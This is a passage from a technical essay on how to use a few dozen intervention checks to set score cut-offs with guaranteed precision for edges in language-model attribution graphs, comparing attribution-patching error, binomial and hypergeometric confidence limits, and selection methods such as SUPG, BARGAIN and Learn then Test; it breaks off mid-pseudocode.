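They tested the score on 3,600 measurements of attention heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a small language model. With a threshold of 0.3, it flagged 40% of the estimates, including 89% of those that were off by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much. These figures imply that about 3% of the unflagged estimates were too, so the score is much more reliable at identifying accurate estimates than inaccurate ones. If a check requires the measured effect to be at least half the predicted size, it fails only when the estimate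 is off by more than half. But a large underestimate would still pass, so a correct flag doesn't mean that the check will fail.

Zhang and Wang found that the error comes mainly from the network downstream, rather than from the neuron's own nonlinear activation function. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole path to the output was 2 to 66 times the neuron's own curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). Correcting estimates with the neuron's own curvature made them far worse, with errors above 750%. A researcher therefore can't judge a score's reliability by looking at the source component, because the error depends on how later layers respond to the change on that prompt.

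The error also depends on the type of component. The median error was between 4% and 8% for attention heads but around 33% to 35% for neurons patched before their activation function. If edges behave similarly, two edges with the same score can have quite different chances of passing. This is an extrapolation, because Zhang and Wang mainly tested heads and neurons rather than edges.

Errors of this kind change rankings as well as magnitudes. Across models and tasks, the scores put between about 68% and 86% of pairs in the same order as the true effects did (Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.35 to 0.72). One head in GPT-2 Small ranked 7th of 144 by its true effect but 27th by its score, which underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4. Keeping only the 20 highest-scoring heads would have dropped it. Its reliability score was 1.32, which would have flagged it.

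Adding the second-order term to the estimate reduced the median error by 72% to 90% for attention heads and by 56% to 67% for those neurons. The correction takes little extra computing time. Scoring the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 Small took 5.8 seconds instead of 1.6. However, the correction can increase the error when the change is large. On one task in Pythia-410M, the error on the five most important heads rose from 22% to 47%, and the researchers had to split the change into five smaller steps to bring it down to 18%. Better scores, whether from this correction or from a method that learns from a few exact measurements, should improve the ranking, but the researcher still has to find out what precision the new ranking gives.

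### Agreement in one model doesn't carry over to another

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) applies the same comparison to two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. Wulff and Cangelosi altered the instructions, for example replacing "left" with "right", and estimated how much each layer's response to the altered wording affected the robot's predicted movements. They then measured the effects of selected layers with activation patching.

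The Spearman correlation between estimates and measurements was 0.97 for the first model, GR00T N1.7, and 0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, for the second, π0.5. Changes of direction caused the worst disagreements. In four layers of π0.5, the estimates were close to zero or slightly positive while the measured effects were clearly negative. Leaving out these changes raised the correlation for π0.5 only to 0.25.

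These are effects of whole layers, and the two models differ in many ways, so the study doesn't establish why one is so much easier to approximate. But the difference makes it hard to defend using a reliability figure from another model, since good results for attribution patching on GR00T N1.7 would have wrongly suggested that it could be trusted on π0.5.

### Two rankings with the same correlation and different precision

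Even if a researcher knows the rank correlation between scores and check results in their own graph, they can't work out the precision at any cut-off from that correlation alone.

Ranking A is the example graph's own ranking. Ranking B is the same except for 80 swaps, each between an edge that would pass the check and one exactly 400 places away that would fail. Forty of the swaps move passing edges down from the top 200, and half of those edges come from the top 100. The other 40 swaps move passing edges up from below rank 1,200.

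When the outcome is pass or fail, Spearman's correlation between high scores and passing is

$$\rho = \frac{\bar r_{fail} - \bar r_{pass}}{\sigma_r}\,\sqrt{p\,(1-p)}$$

where $\bar r_{pass}$ and $\bar r_{fail}$ are the average ranks of the two groups, $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of all the ranks and $p$ is the base rate. The swaps leave every term unchanged. If the passing edges are spread evenly within each band of the original table, the average ranks are about 503 and 1,224, the standard deviation is 577, and $\rho$ is 0.58 for both rankings.

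| Retained edges | A: would survive | A: precision | B: would survive | B: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 98 | 98% | 78 | 78% |
| Top 200 | 190 | 95% | 150 | 75% |
| Top 400 | 340 | 85% | 300 | 75% |
| Top 800 | 520 | 65% | 520 | 65% |
| All 2,000 | 620 | 31% | 620 | 31% |

A researcher who wants 90% precision can keep 200 edges with ranking A, but none of these cut-offs reaches 90% with ranking B. The correlation depends on the whole ranking, so an improvement among edges that nobody would keep can offset errors at the top. Another common summary, the area under the curve of true-positive rate against false-positive rate, is also the same for A and B.

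The published correlations are even less direct evidence of precision, because they compare scores with effect sizes rather than with pass-or-fail results. If every target moved by exactly 40% of the predicted amount, the effect sizes would correlate perfectly with the scores, but every edge would fail a check that requires at least half the predicted amount. If each target instead moved by a random multiple of the predicted amount, between 0.5 and 50, the correlation could be weak even though every edge would pass.

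### What calibration needs from a score

Calibrating a cut-off here means using checked edges to find out what precision it gives. This mainly requires the pass rate to rise with the score. If it always does, raising the cut-off never lowers precision, because the edges removed pass no more often than those that remain. There is then a single cut-off below which precision falls short of the target. Small dips in the pass rate do little harm, but a large dip among the highest-scoring edges is a bigger problem, because raising the cut-off could then lower precision.

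Attribution patching could produce such a dip. In the earlier example, doubling the change from 0.5 to 1 doubles the score from 1.0 to 2.0, but it quadruples the second-order term to −1.5, so the true effect falls from 0.625 to 0.5. If the true effect must be at least half the predicted size, the edge with the lower score passes and the edge with the higher score fails. Some of the highest scores may be high only because patching changed the activation a lot, and linear estimates are least reliable for large changes. It is unclear how often this happens in real graphs. A plot of pass rates by score band would show this, but correlations can't.

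Setting the cut-off doesn't require scores with accurate magnitudes. If every score were 4.4 times too small, the ranking would be the same and the cut-off would be 4.4 times lower. The underestimated head in GPT-2 Small was a problem because the scores of other heads were not too small by the same factor. If the pass rule refers to a predicted size, the check also needs a sensible prediction, but that prediction can be a different number from the score used to rank the edges.

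A poor ranking mostly lowers recall. If the scores were uninformative, precision would stay close to the base rate at nearly every cut-off, and a sound procedure with a 90% target should almost always return no cut-off.

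## How much can a few dozen checks say about precision at one fixed cut-off?

A researcher can't determine precision from edge scores alone and has to check some of the retained edges. The easiest case to analyse is a random sample of the edges retained by one cut-off that was fixed before any checks. The guarantees below can fail if the researcher compares many cut-offs on one sample or uses edges picked for other reasons, so those cases need other methods.

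Only checks on retained edges count toward the precision estimate. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (Anglin, 2026) makes the same point about text classifiers, where the sample size for precision is the number of texts the classifier marked as positive. In the example graph, the top 200 edges are a tenth of the total, so sampling from the whole graph would take about 290 checks to get 29 from the top 200.

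Each edge would either pass the check or fail it, whether or not anyone runs it, so the only randomness is in which edges the researcher samples. The researcher therefore needs no theory of why some edges are false. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) treats its data the same way in a method for labelling datasets partly with AI and partly with experts.

### When every check passes

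A lower confidence limit is roughly the lowest precision that is still plausible given the results. It is one-sided because the researcher only needs to guard against precision that is too low.

Suppose a share $p$ of the retained edges would survive, and the researcher checks $n$ edges drawn independently. The chance that they all pass is $p^n$. With a precision of 90%, ten checks all pass 35% of the time, so ten passes in a row are weak evidence that precision is above 90%. For 95% confidence, the chance of a perfect run has to be at most 5% when precision is at the target:

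$$p^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln p}$$

The inequality flips because $\ln p$ is negative. For a 90% target the right-hand side is $-2.996/{-0.105} = 28.4$, so the researcher needs 29 passes and no failures. A perfect run is even less likely if the true precision is below 90%, so 29 checks are also enough for any lower precision. The number of checks needed is approximately 3 divided by the share of false edges the target allows, which gives 30 for a 90% target and 300 for 99%.

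The researcher can also plan to tolerate one failure. The chance of at most one failure in $n$ checks is $p^n + n(1-p)p^{n-1}$, and the number of checks required is the smallest $n$ for which this chance is at most 5% when $p$ equals the target precision. The same method works for tolerating two failures.

| Target precision | Checks if none may fail | Checks if one may fail | Checks if two may fail |
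|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

A few dozen checks can therefore support a target of 80% or 90%, but 99% is out of reach.

The researcher has to pick one entry in the table in advance. Suppose they instead check 29 edges, extend the sample to 46 if any fail, and extend it again to 61 if more than one has failed by then. Each step on its own is a 95% procedure, but a cut-off with a precision just under 90% passes about 9% of the time because it has three chances to pass. A researcher who wants to keep adding checks needs a confidence sequence, a series of limits that hold at all sample sizes at once. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020) constructs one for pass-or-fail results that arrive one at a time. Its limits are looser than the limit for a single planned sample.

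### Five limits for 28 passes out of 30

When some checks fail, the exact method is the Clopper–Pearson limit. For $x$ passes in $n$ checks, it is the precision $L$ at which a result at least this good would occur exactly 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{k=x}^{n}\binom{n}{k}L^k(1-L)^{n-k} = 0.05$$

*The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) gives the limit as a quantile of a beta distribution, which most statistical software can compute. For 28 passes out of 30, it is the 5% quantile of Beta(28, 3), or 80.5%. So although 93% of the checks passed, the researcher can claim only that precision is at least about 80%. If every check passes, the equation becomes $L^n = 0.05$, as in the earlier case.

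Software often reports a two-sided 95% interval by default, which puts only 2.5% on each side. With that interval's lower limit, reaching a 90% target would take 36 passes in a row instead of 29. A two-sided 90% interval gives the correct lower limit.

There are several alternatives. The normal approximation, also called the Wald interval, subtracts 1.645 standard errors from the observed pass rate $\hat p$:

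$$\hat p - 1.645\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$$

The Wilson limit also uses a normal curve, but it calculates the standard error from each candidate precision instead of the observed rate. A Bayesian limit starts from a prior belief about precision and updates it with the check results. With a uniform prior, 28 passes and 2 failures give the posterior Beta(29, 3), and its 5% quantile is the limit. The uniform prior counts as one pass and one failure, while the Jeffreys prior, a common alternative, counts as half of each.

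The third column below gives the smallest sample with no failures that would meet a 90% target under each method. The last column gives the chance that a cut-off with precision just under 90% would pass that test.

| Method | Limit for 28 of 30 | Passes in a row needed for 90% | Chance of wrong acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 80.5% | 29 | 4.7% |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 81.1% | 28 | 5.2% |
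| Wilson | 81.7% | 25 | 7.2% |
| Beta posterior, Jeffreys prior | 82.7% | 18 | 15% |
| Normal approximation | 85.8% | 1 | 90% |

The normal approximation is useless when no checks have failed, because the estimated standard error is then zero and the lower limit is 100%, even after a single check. It also does badly in less extreme cases. With 30 checks and a 90% target, it still accepts a cut-off after one failure, so a cut-off with a precision just under 90% is accepted 18% of the time.

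Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that the accuracy of the normal approximation varies unpredictably. With 100 observations, a nominal 95% interval contains the true proportion 95.2% of the time if that proportion is 89.4%, but only 91.1% of the time if it is 89.3%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advised against using the approximation for AI evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. In Anglin's simulations with fewer than 50 cases and high proportions, the figure was often below 90% and sometimes 60% or less.

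Researchers disagree more about what to use instead. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a beta posterior and consider Clopper–Pearson too wide, and Brown and colleagues recommend Wilson or Jeffreys for samples of 40 or fewer. But those recommendations are for two-sided intervals, where an error at one end can offset an error at the other. In *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion*, Liu and Kott compared one-sided 95% limits for samples of 30. Clopper–Pearson's coverage never fell below 95%. Jeffreys fell well short at extreme proportions, and even the two methods that Liu and Kott rated best dropped to 88% and 90% at worst. Wilson's lower limits were mostly conservative for high proportions, although the table shows that this isn't always true with fewer checks.

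Clopper–Pearson suits a precision target because it guards against the worst possible proportion. Here the worst case is a cut-off whose precision lies just below the target, and a researcher could easily end up with one. Thulin gives a fair account of the opposing case, that an approximate method can have the right coverage on average over all proportions, but average coverage doesn't help much in the worst case. In the example, the Clopper–Pearson bound is only about two percentage points more conservative than the Jeffreys bound.

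The uniform prior is a reasonable second choice. Thulin's results imply that its lower limit equals the Clopper–Pearson limit with one extra pass added to the data, so it requires 28 passes instead of 29. It also allows the more natural statement that precision is above 81.1% with 95% probability, provided that the researcher considered every precision equally likely before the checks.

### Good cut-offs often fail the test

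The procedure rarely accepts a bad cut-off, but it often rejects a good one. The top 200 edges of the example graph have a precision of 95%, above a 90% target. If the researcher draws 29 of these edges independently, the chance that all 29 pass is $0.95^{29}$, or 23%. So more than three times out of four, the researcher could not justify this cut-off, even though it meets the target.

The power of the test is the chance of accepting a cut-off whose true precision is above the target. Power depends mostly on how far above it is, and using a larger sample that allows some failures also raises power.

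| Plan for a 90% target | Accepted if precision is just under 90% | Accepted if it is 95% | Accepted if it is 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 checks, no failures | 4.7% | 23% | 56% |
| 46 checks, at most 1 failure | 4.8% | 32% | 77% |
| 61 checks, at most 2 failures | 4.9% | 41% | 88% |

All three plans protect equally well against accepting a bad cut-off. The first plan uses 29 checks, the smallest sample that can succeed at all, and it is likely to succeed only if almost every retained edge is real. To have about a four-in-five chance of accepting a cut-off whose true precision is 95%, a researcher would need around 180 independent checks and could allow 11 failures.

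A failed test doesn't show that precision is below the target. If 28 of 29 checks pass, the lower limit is about 85%, but an upper limit calculated the same way is 99.8%. The researcher can still report the lower limit, which is valid at 95% confidence if the cut-off and sample size were fixed in advance.

### Using the size of the graph

The calculations so far treat each check as an independent draw, as if the researcher could draw the same edge twice. In practice, the retained edges are a finite set and nobody checks one twice. Each pass therefore leaves one fewer real edge to check, which makes the next pass slightly less likely and a perfect run slightly stronger evidence.

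The hypergeometric distribution describes this kind of sampling. If $M$ of $N$ retained edges would survive and the researcher checks $n$ different ones, the chance of exactly $x$ passes is, in the notation of Bartroff, Lorden and Wang (2021), in *Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes*,

$$P(X=x) = \binom{M}{x}\binom{N-M}{n-x}\Big/\binom{N}{n}$$

To meet a 90% target, a set of 200 edges needs at least 180 real ones. The set that comes closest while still missing the target has 179. The chance that every check passes is then

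$$\frac{179}{200}\times\frac{178}{199}\times\frac{177}{198}\times\cdots$$

with one factor per check. After 25 checks the product is 5.2%, and after 26 it is 4.5%. So 26 passes in a row are enough for 200 retained edges, compared with 29 for independent draws. The saving depends on how many edges the cut-off retains.

| Retained edges | Passes in a row needed for a 90% target |
|---|---|
| 100 | 23 |
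| 200 | 26 |
| 400 | 27 |
| 800 | 28 |
| 2,000 | 29 |

With 26 checks, the top 200 edges would pass 24% of the time instead of 23%, a tiny gain in power. The top 100, of which 98 are real, would pass a test of 23 checks 59% of the time, mainly because their precision is further above the target.

The finite number of edges matters much more for larger samples. If the researcher checks 100 of the top 200 edges and allows up to six failures, they would accept the cut-off 83% of the time. With independent draws, similar power requires about 180 checks.

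The exact calculation takes a computer almost no time, so there is little reason to use a looser bound. *Hypergeometric Distribution Revisited* (2024) derives confidence limits from tail inequalities, which replace the exact sum with a simpler formula. With small samples, such formulas can require more checks than the exact calculation. Hoeffding's inequality, probably the best known, would require 150 passes in a row for a 90% target.

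### When one intervention labels many edges

Switching off a source feature can change all of its targets in a single run, so a researcher can label every retained edge leaving that source with little more work than labeling one. However, these labels may not all count as separate checks.

However, edges from the same source tend to pass or fail together. If the transcoder misrepresents the source, or other features compensate when the source is switched off, many of the source's edges will fail at once. In the extreme case where all edges from a source share the same result, 30 labels from three sources are only as informative as three independent labels.

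Even moderate dependence between edges makes the checks much less reliable. Suppose precision is 90% and the researcher draws three sources with ten edges each. Suppose also that each source's pass rate follows a beta distribution, and that results for two edges from the same source have a correlation of 0.2. All 30 edges would then pass 19% of the time, compared with 4.2% if they were independent. A researcher who treated the labels as independent would accept this borderline cut-off nearly one time in five.

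This problem comes from drawing whole sources. If the researcher draws individual edges at random, the hypergeometric limit remains exact even when all the false edges start from the same few sources, because the draw does not depend on the edges' sources. The simplest remedy is therefore to draw individual edges and count only their labels, even though each run also labels other edges. For the top 200 edges, this takes at most 26 runs.

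Throwing away the other labels is wasteful, though. Survey statisticians measure how much they are worth with the design effect. With $m$ edges per source and a within-source correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the observed pass rate grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

and dividing the number of labels by this factor gives the effective sample size. With 10 edges per source and a correlation of 0.2 the factor is 2.8, so 100 labels are worth about 36 independent ones. This assumes that the 100 are a small part of the retained edges. The extra labels still help, since ten runs that labelled one edge each would give only ten.

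If 96 of the 100 labels were passes, the exact lower confidence limit on precision would be 91% for independent draws, enough for a 90% target. With an effective sample size of 36, the limit is about 86%. Anglin found that a further correction is necessary when there are few clusters, because the variation between them is uncertain. With ten sources, this correction reduces the effective sample size to about 29 and the limit to about 84%.

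The value of $\rho$ for attribution edges is unknown, and it can vary widely between settings. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured it for AI benchmarks in which groups of problems share a source. On a benchmark of mathematics problems generated from templates, $\rho$ was 0.74. Drawing 100 problems from 10 templates gave scores with a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points, compared with 2.7 when each problem came from a different template. On a programming benchmark whose tasks come from 12 code repositories, the typical value was only 0.034. With ten edges per source, 100 labels would carry as much information as 13 independent labels if $\rho$ were 0.74, and 77 if it were 0.034.

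A researcher can avoid assuming a value for $\rho$ by resampling whole sources, a method called the cluster bootstrap:

1. From the checked sources, draw the same number again at random, with repeats allowed.
2. Take all the labels from each source drawn and calculate the pass rate.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and use the 5% quantile of the pass rates as the lower limit.

If every label is a pass, every resample has a pass rate of 100%, so the limit is 100% too. Anglin fixes this by adding an artificial cluster with one pass and one failure. A handful of sources is also too few to measure how much sources vary, and this weakness is harder to fix. In Qiu's tests, nominal 95% intervals from this method contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two repositories and never with one. Taking $\rho$ from separate pilot data instead raised coverage to between 93%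 and 98% for scores based on single attempts. For edges, the pilot data could come from earlier graphs of the same model, but the researcher would have to assume that $\rho$ still applies to the new graph.

A researcher can also bound precision by source without estimating $\rho$. They draw sources with probabilities proportional to their number of retained edges, allowing repeats, and count a source as a pass only if all its retained edges pass. The chance of drawing such a source can't exceed the precision, so 29 passing sources in a row are enough for a 90% target. This bound is exact but strict, because one false edge out of ten fails the whole source. A less strict version scores each source by the share of its edges that pass, and applies a limit for averages of numbers between 0 and 1. Candès and colleagues suggest betting-based limits of this kind for small samples.

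## How is the cut-off chosen without spoiling the guarantee?

A confidence limit for one fixed cut-off is no longer valid if the researcher uses the same checks to choose between several cut-offs. The cut-off that looks best may really be good, or it may look good only because of which edges happened to be checked, and chance has a large effect when there are only a few dozen checks.

### Lucky cut-offs

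The obvious rule, taking the loosest cut-off whose sample precision reaches the target, can miss the target by chance. Sample precision is the share of checked edges above the cut-off that passed. Suppose the target is 90% and a researcher checks 40 random edges from the top 400 of the example graph. Only 85% of those 400 edges are real, but in a quarter of all samples at least 36 of the 40 will pass. The rule then keeps the top 400 and misses the target.

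This example understates the problem because it includes only one cut-off that is slightly too loose. If the real edges are spread evenly within each band of the table, precision falls below 90% at about 267 edges, so a researcher who tries every possible cut-off will try many with precision just under 90%. If 30 checked edges lie above such a cut-off, there is a 65% chance that at least 27 of them pass. The rule returns the loosest cut-off whose checked edges reach the target, so its true precision will be too low if even one of these cut-offs reaches the target by chance.

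The rule does fail this badly in practice. Kang, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies*, report that it can miss its target up to 80% of the time. When they targeted 90% precision in 100 runs on each of six datasets, the worst runs reached only about 20%. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, found a similar problem when setting how confident a cheap AI judge must be for its verdict to be accepted without consulting a stronger judge. With about 100 labels, a threshold based on the sample average lost more than two points of accuracy about 45% of the time. Basing the threshold on a lower confidence limit instead reduced this to about 5%.

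Fixing the candidate thresholds in advance helps, but it isn't enough to guarantee the target precision. *What Should We Remove?* (2026), which concerns training data that overlaps with test questions, fixes five candidate thresholds before anyone looks at a label. It also counts every uncertain label as an error and reports a failure if no threshold reaches 90%. But the rule compares the precision measured in a sample with the target, so a threshold whose true precision is below 90% can still qualify by luck.

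### The problem as SUPG states it

Kang and colleagues built SUPG, a system that selects records from a database when checking each one takes a lot of work. One of their users wanted to find hummingbirds in about nine months of video. A model that takes little compute to run scores every frame, a person checks some of them, and SUPG chooses a cut-off score and returns every frame above it. Setting a cut-off in an attribution graph is the same problem, with edges in place of frames and an intervention check in place of the person.

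The researcher chooses a target precision $\gamma$, an error probability $\delta$ and a maximum number of checks. The procedure uses the results of the checks to choose a cut-off $\hat t$, which has to satisfy

$$\Pr\left[\text{precision}(\hat t) \ge \gamma\right] \ge 1-\delta$$

For a 90% target at 95% confidence, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\delta$ is 0.05. A procedure can always satisfy the condition by returning no cut-off, so the best procedure is the one that satisfies it with the highest recall.

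Kang and colleagues point out that precision doesn't always fall as the cut-off loosens. Suppose 16 of the top 20 edges in a graph are real, and so are 78 of the next 80. Precision is then 80% for the top 20 but 94% for the top 100. A researcher who has shown that one cut-off meets the target can't assume that every stricter one does.

Other error measures are easier to handle. Candès and colleagues limit errors as a share of all items in a dataset, including those that experts label. The equivalent here would be the number of false edges retained, divided by all 2,000 edges. This share never falls as the cut-off loosens, so once it exceeds the limit, no looser cut-off can qualify. Precision can rise or fall as the cut-off loosens, because it is divided by the number of retained edges, which also changes.

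### Dividing the error probability

One valid procedure is to calculate a lower confidence limit at every candidate cut-off but make each limit stricter:

1. Before any checks, fix a list of $m$ candidate cut-offs.
2. For each candidate, calculate a lower limit from a random sample of its retained edges, with error probability $\delta/m$ instead of $\delta$.
3. Return the loosest candidate whose lower limit reaches the target.

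Each of the $m$ limits has at most a $\delta/m$ chance of being too high, so the chance that any of them is too high is at most $\delta$ (the Bonferroni correction). This holds even when the samples overlap, and the researcher can choose among the qualifying candidates in any way, including by looking at the results.

With four candidate cut-offs and a total error probability of 5%, each gets 1.25%. If the draws are independent and every tested edge passes, the researcher needs the smallest $n$ for which $0.9^n \le 0.0125$, which is 42, compared with 29 for a single candidate. The number grows slowly with more candidates, to 51 for ten and 57 for twenty. *ShiftGuard* (2026), which sets thresholds for image classifiers, divides 5% among 315 candidate rules. At a 90% target, that division would require only 84 passes in a row.

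The requirements are a little lower when the calculation takes into account that the retained edges are a finite set:

| Retained edges | Passes in a row at 5% | Passes in a row at 1.25% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23 | 32 |
| 200 | 26 | 36 |
| 400 | 27 | 39 |
| 800 | 28 | 40 |

SUPG's basic method for precision targets also divides the error probability. It draws a uniform sample, sorts the checked records by score and places a candidate cut-off after every 100 labels. It calculates a lower limit on precision for each candidate and returns the loosest one whose limit exceeds the target.

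### Testing from strict to loose

The researcher can avoid the division by testing the candidates in a fixed order:

1. Before any checks, list the candidates from strict to loose.
2. Test the strictest one at the full error probability $\delta$.
3. If it passes, test the next one, again at the full $\delta$.
4. Stop at the first candidate that fails, and return the last one that passed.

Running several tests at 5% each still leaves at most a 5% chance of returning a bad cut-off, meaning one whose true precision is below the target. The procedure can get past the first bad candidate on the list only by accepting it. It therefore can't return any bad cut-off without accepting that first one, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

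*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives the general form of this method. For each candidate setting of a model, it calculates a p-value for the hypothesis that the error rate is too high. For an edge cut-off with $x$ passes in $n$ independent checks, the p-value is the chance of at least $x$ passes if precision were exactly at the target. It then applies any method that limits the chance of wrongly rejecting even one of these hypotheses, such as dividing the error probability among them or testing them in a fixed order. *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) uses the fixed order to lengthen lists of recommendations until a test fails.

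Learn then Test can set several cut-offs at once, even if the error rate doesn't change steadily with them. This suits attribution graphs because the usual pruning algorithm has one threshold for nodes and another for edges. A researcher could treat each pair of thresholds as one candidate and test the pairs in an order fixed before the checks. Any such order is valid, but testing will often stop early if the order is poor.

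The main danger of testing from strict to loose cut-offs is a dip in precision at the top of the ranking. In the graph where only 16 of the top 20 edges are real, a researcher who starts with the top 20 will probably stop there, even though the top 100 meets the target. The simplest remedy is to start with a larger set. Angelopoulos and colleagues also allow several starting points if the researcher divides the error probability among them. With two starting points, each test has an error probability of 2.5%, and with independent draws it needs 36 consecutive passes instead of 29.

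### A second sample for confirmation

The researcher can also choose the cut-off using one sample and test it on another. Any method of choosing is allowed, including a plot of pass rates, a fitted curve or a hunch. The researcher then fixes the cut-off, draws a new random sample from the edges it retains and runs a single test at 5%. The earlier checks can't bias this test because the new draw doesn't depend on them.

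If the new draw includes an edge that the researcher has already checked, they can reuse the result. But they shouldn't exclude edges from the draw because of their earlier results. They could exclude all previously checked edges, but then the limit would apply only to the remaining ones.

However, the first sample adds nothing to the confidence limit. After 30 exploratory checks, the researcher still needs 26 passes in a row to confirm a cut-off that keeps 200 edges. They get only one attempt, so it makes sense to choose a cut-off whose precision looks comfortably above the target. This procedure is most useful when the researcher knows little about the ranking and can't name sensible candidate cut-offs in advance.

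### BARGAIN and the trouble with SUPG's limits

SUPG calculates its lower limits with a normal approximation, which becomes exact only as the number of labels grows without bound. Kang and colleagues found it adequate for samples above 100 and left guarantees for small samples to future work. SUPG also works in steps of 100 labels, so a few dozen checks are too few for even one step.

Using smaller steps would make things worse, because the normal approximation accepts any cut-off with no failed checks. If ten checked edges lie above a cut-off whose precision is 85%, there is a 20% chance that all ten pass. Dividing the error probability doesn't help, because the larger multiplier is applied to a standard error of zero.

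Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran (2025), in *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy*, address this with BARGAIN, whose guarantee holds for any number of labels. For precision targets it works as follows:

1. Place 20 candidate cut-offs at equal steps down the ranking.
2. Starting with the strictest, draw random records from above the cut-off and label them one at a time.
3. After each label, test whether precision has reached the target. Once the test succeeds, move to the next candidate.
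4. When the labels run out, return the last candidate that succeeded.

Repeatedly extending a sample would invalidate an ordinary confidence limit, so BARGAIN uses a test based on betting. In a simplified version for a 90% target, the researcher starts with the number 1, multiplies it by 1.056 after every pass and by 0.5 after every failure, and accepts the cut-off if the number reaches 20. If precision is exactly 90%, the average multiplier is $0.9\times1.056+0.1\times0.5$, or 1 after rounding, so the number does not grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the researcher continues. BARGAIN's own test adjusts the multipliers based on the results so far.

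With this test, one refuted edge doesn't end the attempt, but more checks are needed. The simplified version needs 56 passes in a row, almost twice as many as a fixed sample, and each refuted edge adds about 13 more. If 95% of the retained edges are real, acceptance takes around 180 checks on average. A fixed sample is usually better for a researcher limited to a few dozen checks, while BARGAIN's approach suits someone who can keep checking.

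Zeighami and colleagues compared the methods on eight datasets with a 90% precision target, a 10% error probability and 400 labels, averaging over 50 runs. Here is the recall for four of them:

| Dataset | Records | Positive | SUPG | BARGAIN, uniform sample | BARGAIN, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game reviews | 855 | 23% | 59.4% | 54.2% | 89.0% |
| Court opinions | 1,000 | 59% | 75.6% | 86.5% | 84.2% |
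| OntoNotes | 11,165 | 2% | 49.1% | 3.5% | 88.2% |
| ImageNet | 50,000 | 0.1% | 89.7% | 1.0% | 100% |

The uniform version uses the same kind of test and stopping rule but draws one sample from the whole dataset in advance. It does badly when positives are rare because few of the items it labels lie above the strict cut-offs. Much of BARGAIN's advantage therefore comes from how it chooses which items to label. The gap between the methods shrank with smaller budgets, where none achieved good recall.

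All these methods, including SUPG, met the precision target. The failures that Zeighami and colleagues show for SUPG are in meeting a recall target. In one altered dataset, it missed that target more than 75% of the time, when the allowed rate was 10%. The argument against using SUPG's limits for edge precision therefore rests on the small-sample calculation, not on an observed failure with 400 labels.

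Kim, Catheland and Ailamaki (*Fast LLM-Based Semantic Filtering*, 2026) think BARGAIN is too cautious. They add a safety margin only in score ranges with few labels. Their method met a 90% accuracy target on 95% of 60 queries, 20 on each of three document collections. That is a good record, but it doesn't guarantee success on a new kind of data. With only a few dozen checked edges, nearly every part of an attribution graph has few labels, so most of the margin would remain.

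### High probability or on average

Much of the statistical literature instead controls the false discovery rate, which here is the average share of false edges over repeated samples. The share counts as zero when the procedure returns no edges. Keeping this average at or below 10% is a much weaker guarantee than 95% confidence that a returned graph has at least 90% precision.

For instance, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, control the average share of errors among labels that an AI model has produced. They check a small random sample and compare the scores of unchecked items with those of the items found to be wrong. Suppose a researcher has checked $n$ edges drawn from the whole graph and left $m$ unchecked. If the random tie-breaking in the method is set to its most cautious value, the method keeps the largest top-ranked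 set of $j$ unchecked edges for which

$$\frac{r+1}{n+1}\,m \le \alpha\,j$$

where $r$ is the number of refuted edges that rank above the cut-off and $\alpha$ is the permitted average error. The left side is a cautious estimate of how many of the $j$ edges are false.

With 60 checks on the example graph and $\alpha$ at 10%, even a cut-off with no refuted edges above it must keep at least 319 unchecked edges to qualify. The method finds such a cut-off in a bit more than a quarter of samples, but at best about 87% of the edges it keeps are real, so every graph it returns misses the 90% target. In the other samples it returns nothing, which brings the average false share over all samples down to roughly 5%, within the permitted 10%.

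The two guarantees can be converted into each other, but only loosely. To ensure at most a 5% chance that more than 10% of the edges are false, a researcher relying on the average alone would have to keep the average false share to 0.5%. Conversely, a procedure that meets a 90% precision target with 95% confidence limits the average false share to 14.5%. In the worst case, all edges are false in the 5% of samples where the procedure fails, and 10% are false in the rest.

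A researcher who bases an explanation on one graph should use the high-probability guarantee, because low error rates in other graphs don't make up for a high one in that graph. Average control suits a project that produces hundreds of graphs and reports a pooled result, such as how often a certain type of edge occurs. Each graph then needs its own validated set, because an unlucky sample shared by all the graphs can make the cut-off too loose in every one.

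*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) derives limits on the false share that hold at all cut-offs simultaneously with high probability, so the cut-off can be chosen after looking at the data. It reports that these limits are substantially tighter than earlier ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues had found that their own limits of this kind performed poorly, because guaranteeing a limit at every possible cut-off is harder than finding one good cut-off.

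### The example graph from start to finish

For a few dozen checks and a ranking that the researcher trusts, testing from strict to loose is probably the best choice. The following version uses the four candidates from the table and allows no failures:

```
target = 90%, error probability = 5%
candidates = top 100, top 200, top 400, top 800
passes needed = 23, 26, 27, 28
put all 2,000 edges in one random order
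result = none

for each candidate, from strict to loose:
    n = passes needed for this candidate
    sample = the first n edges in the random order
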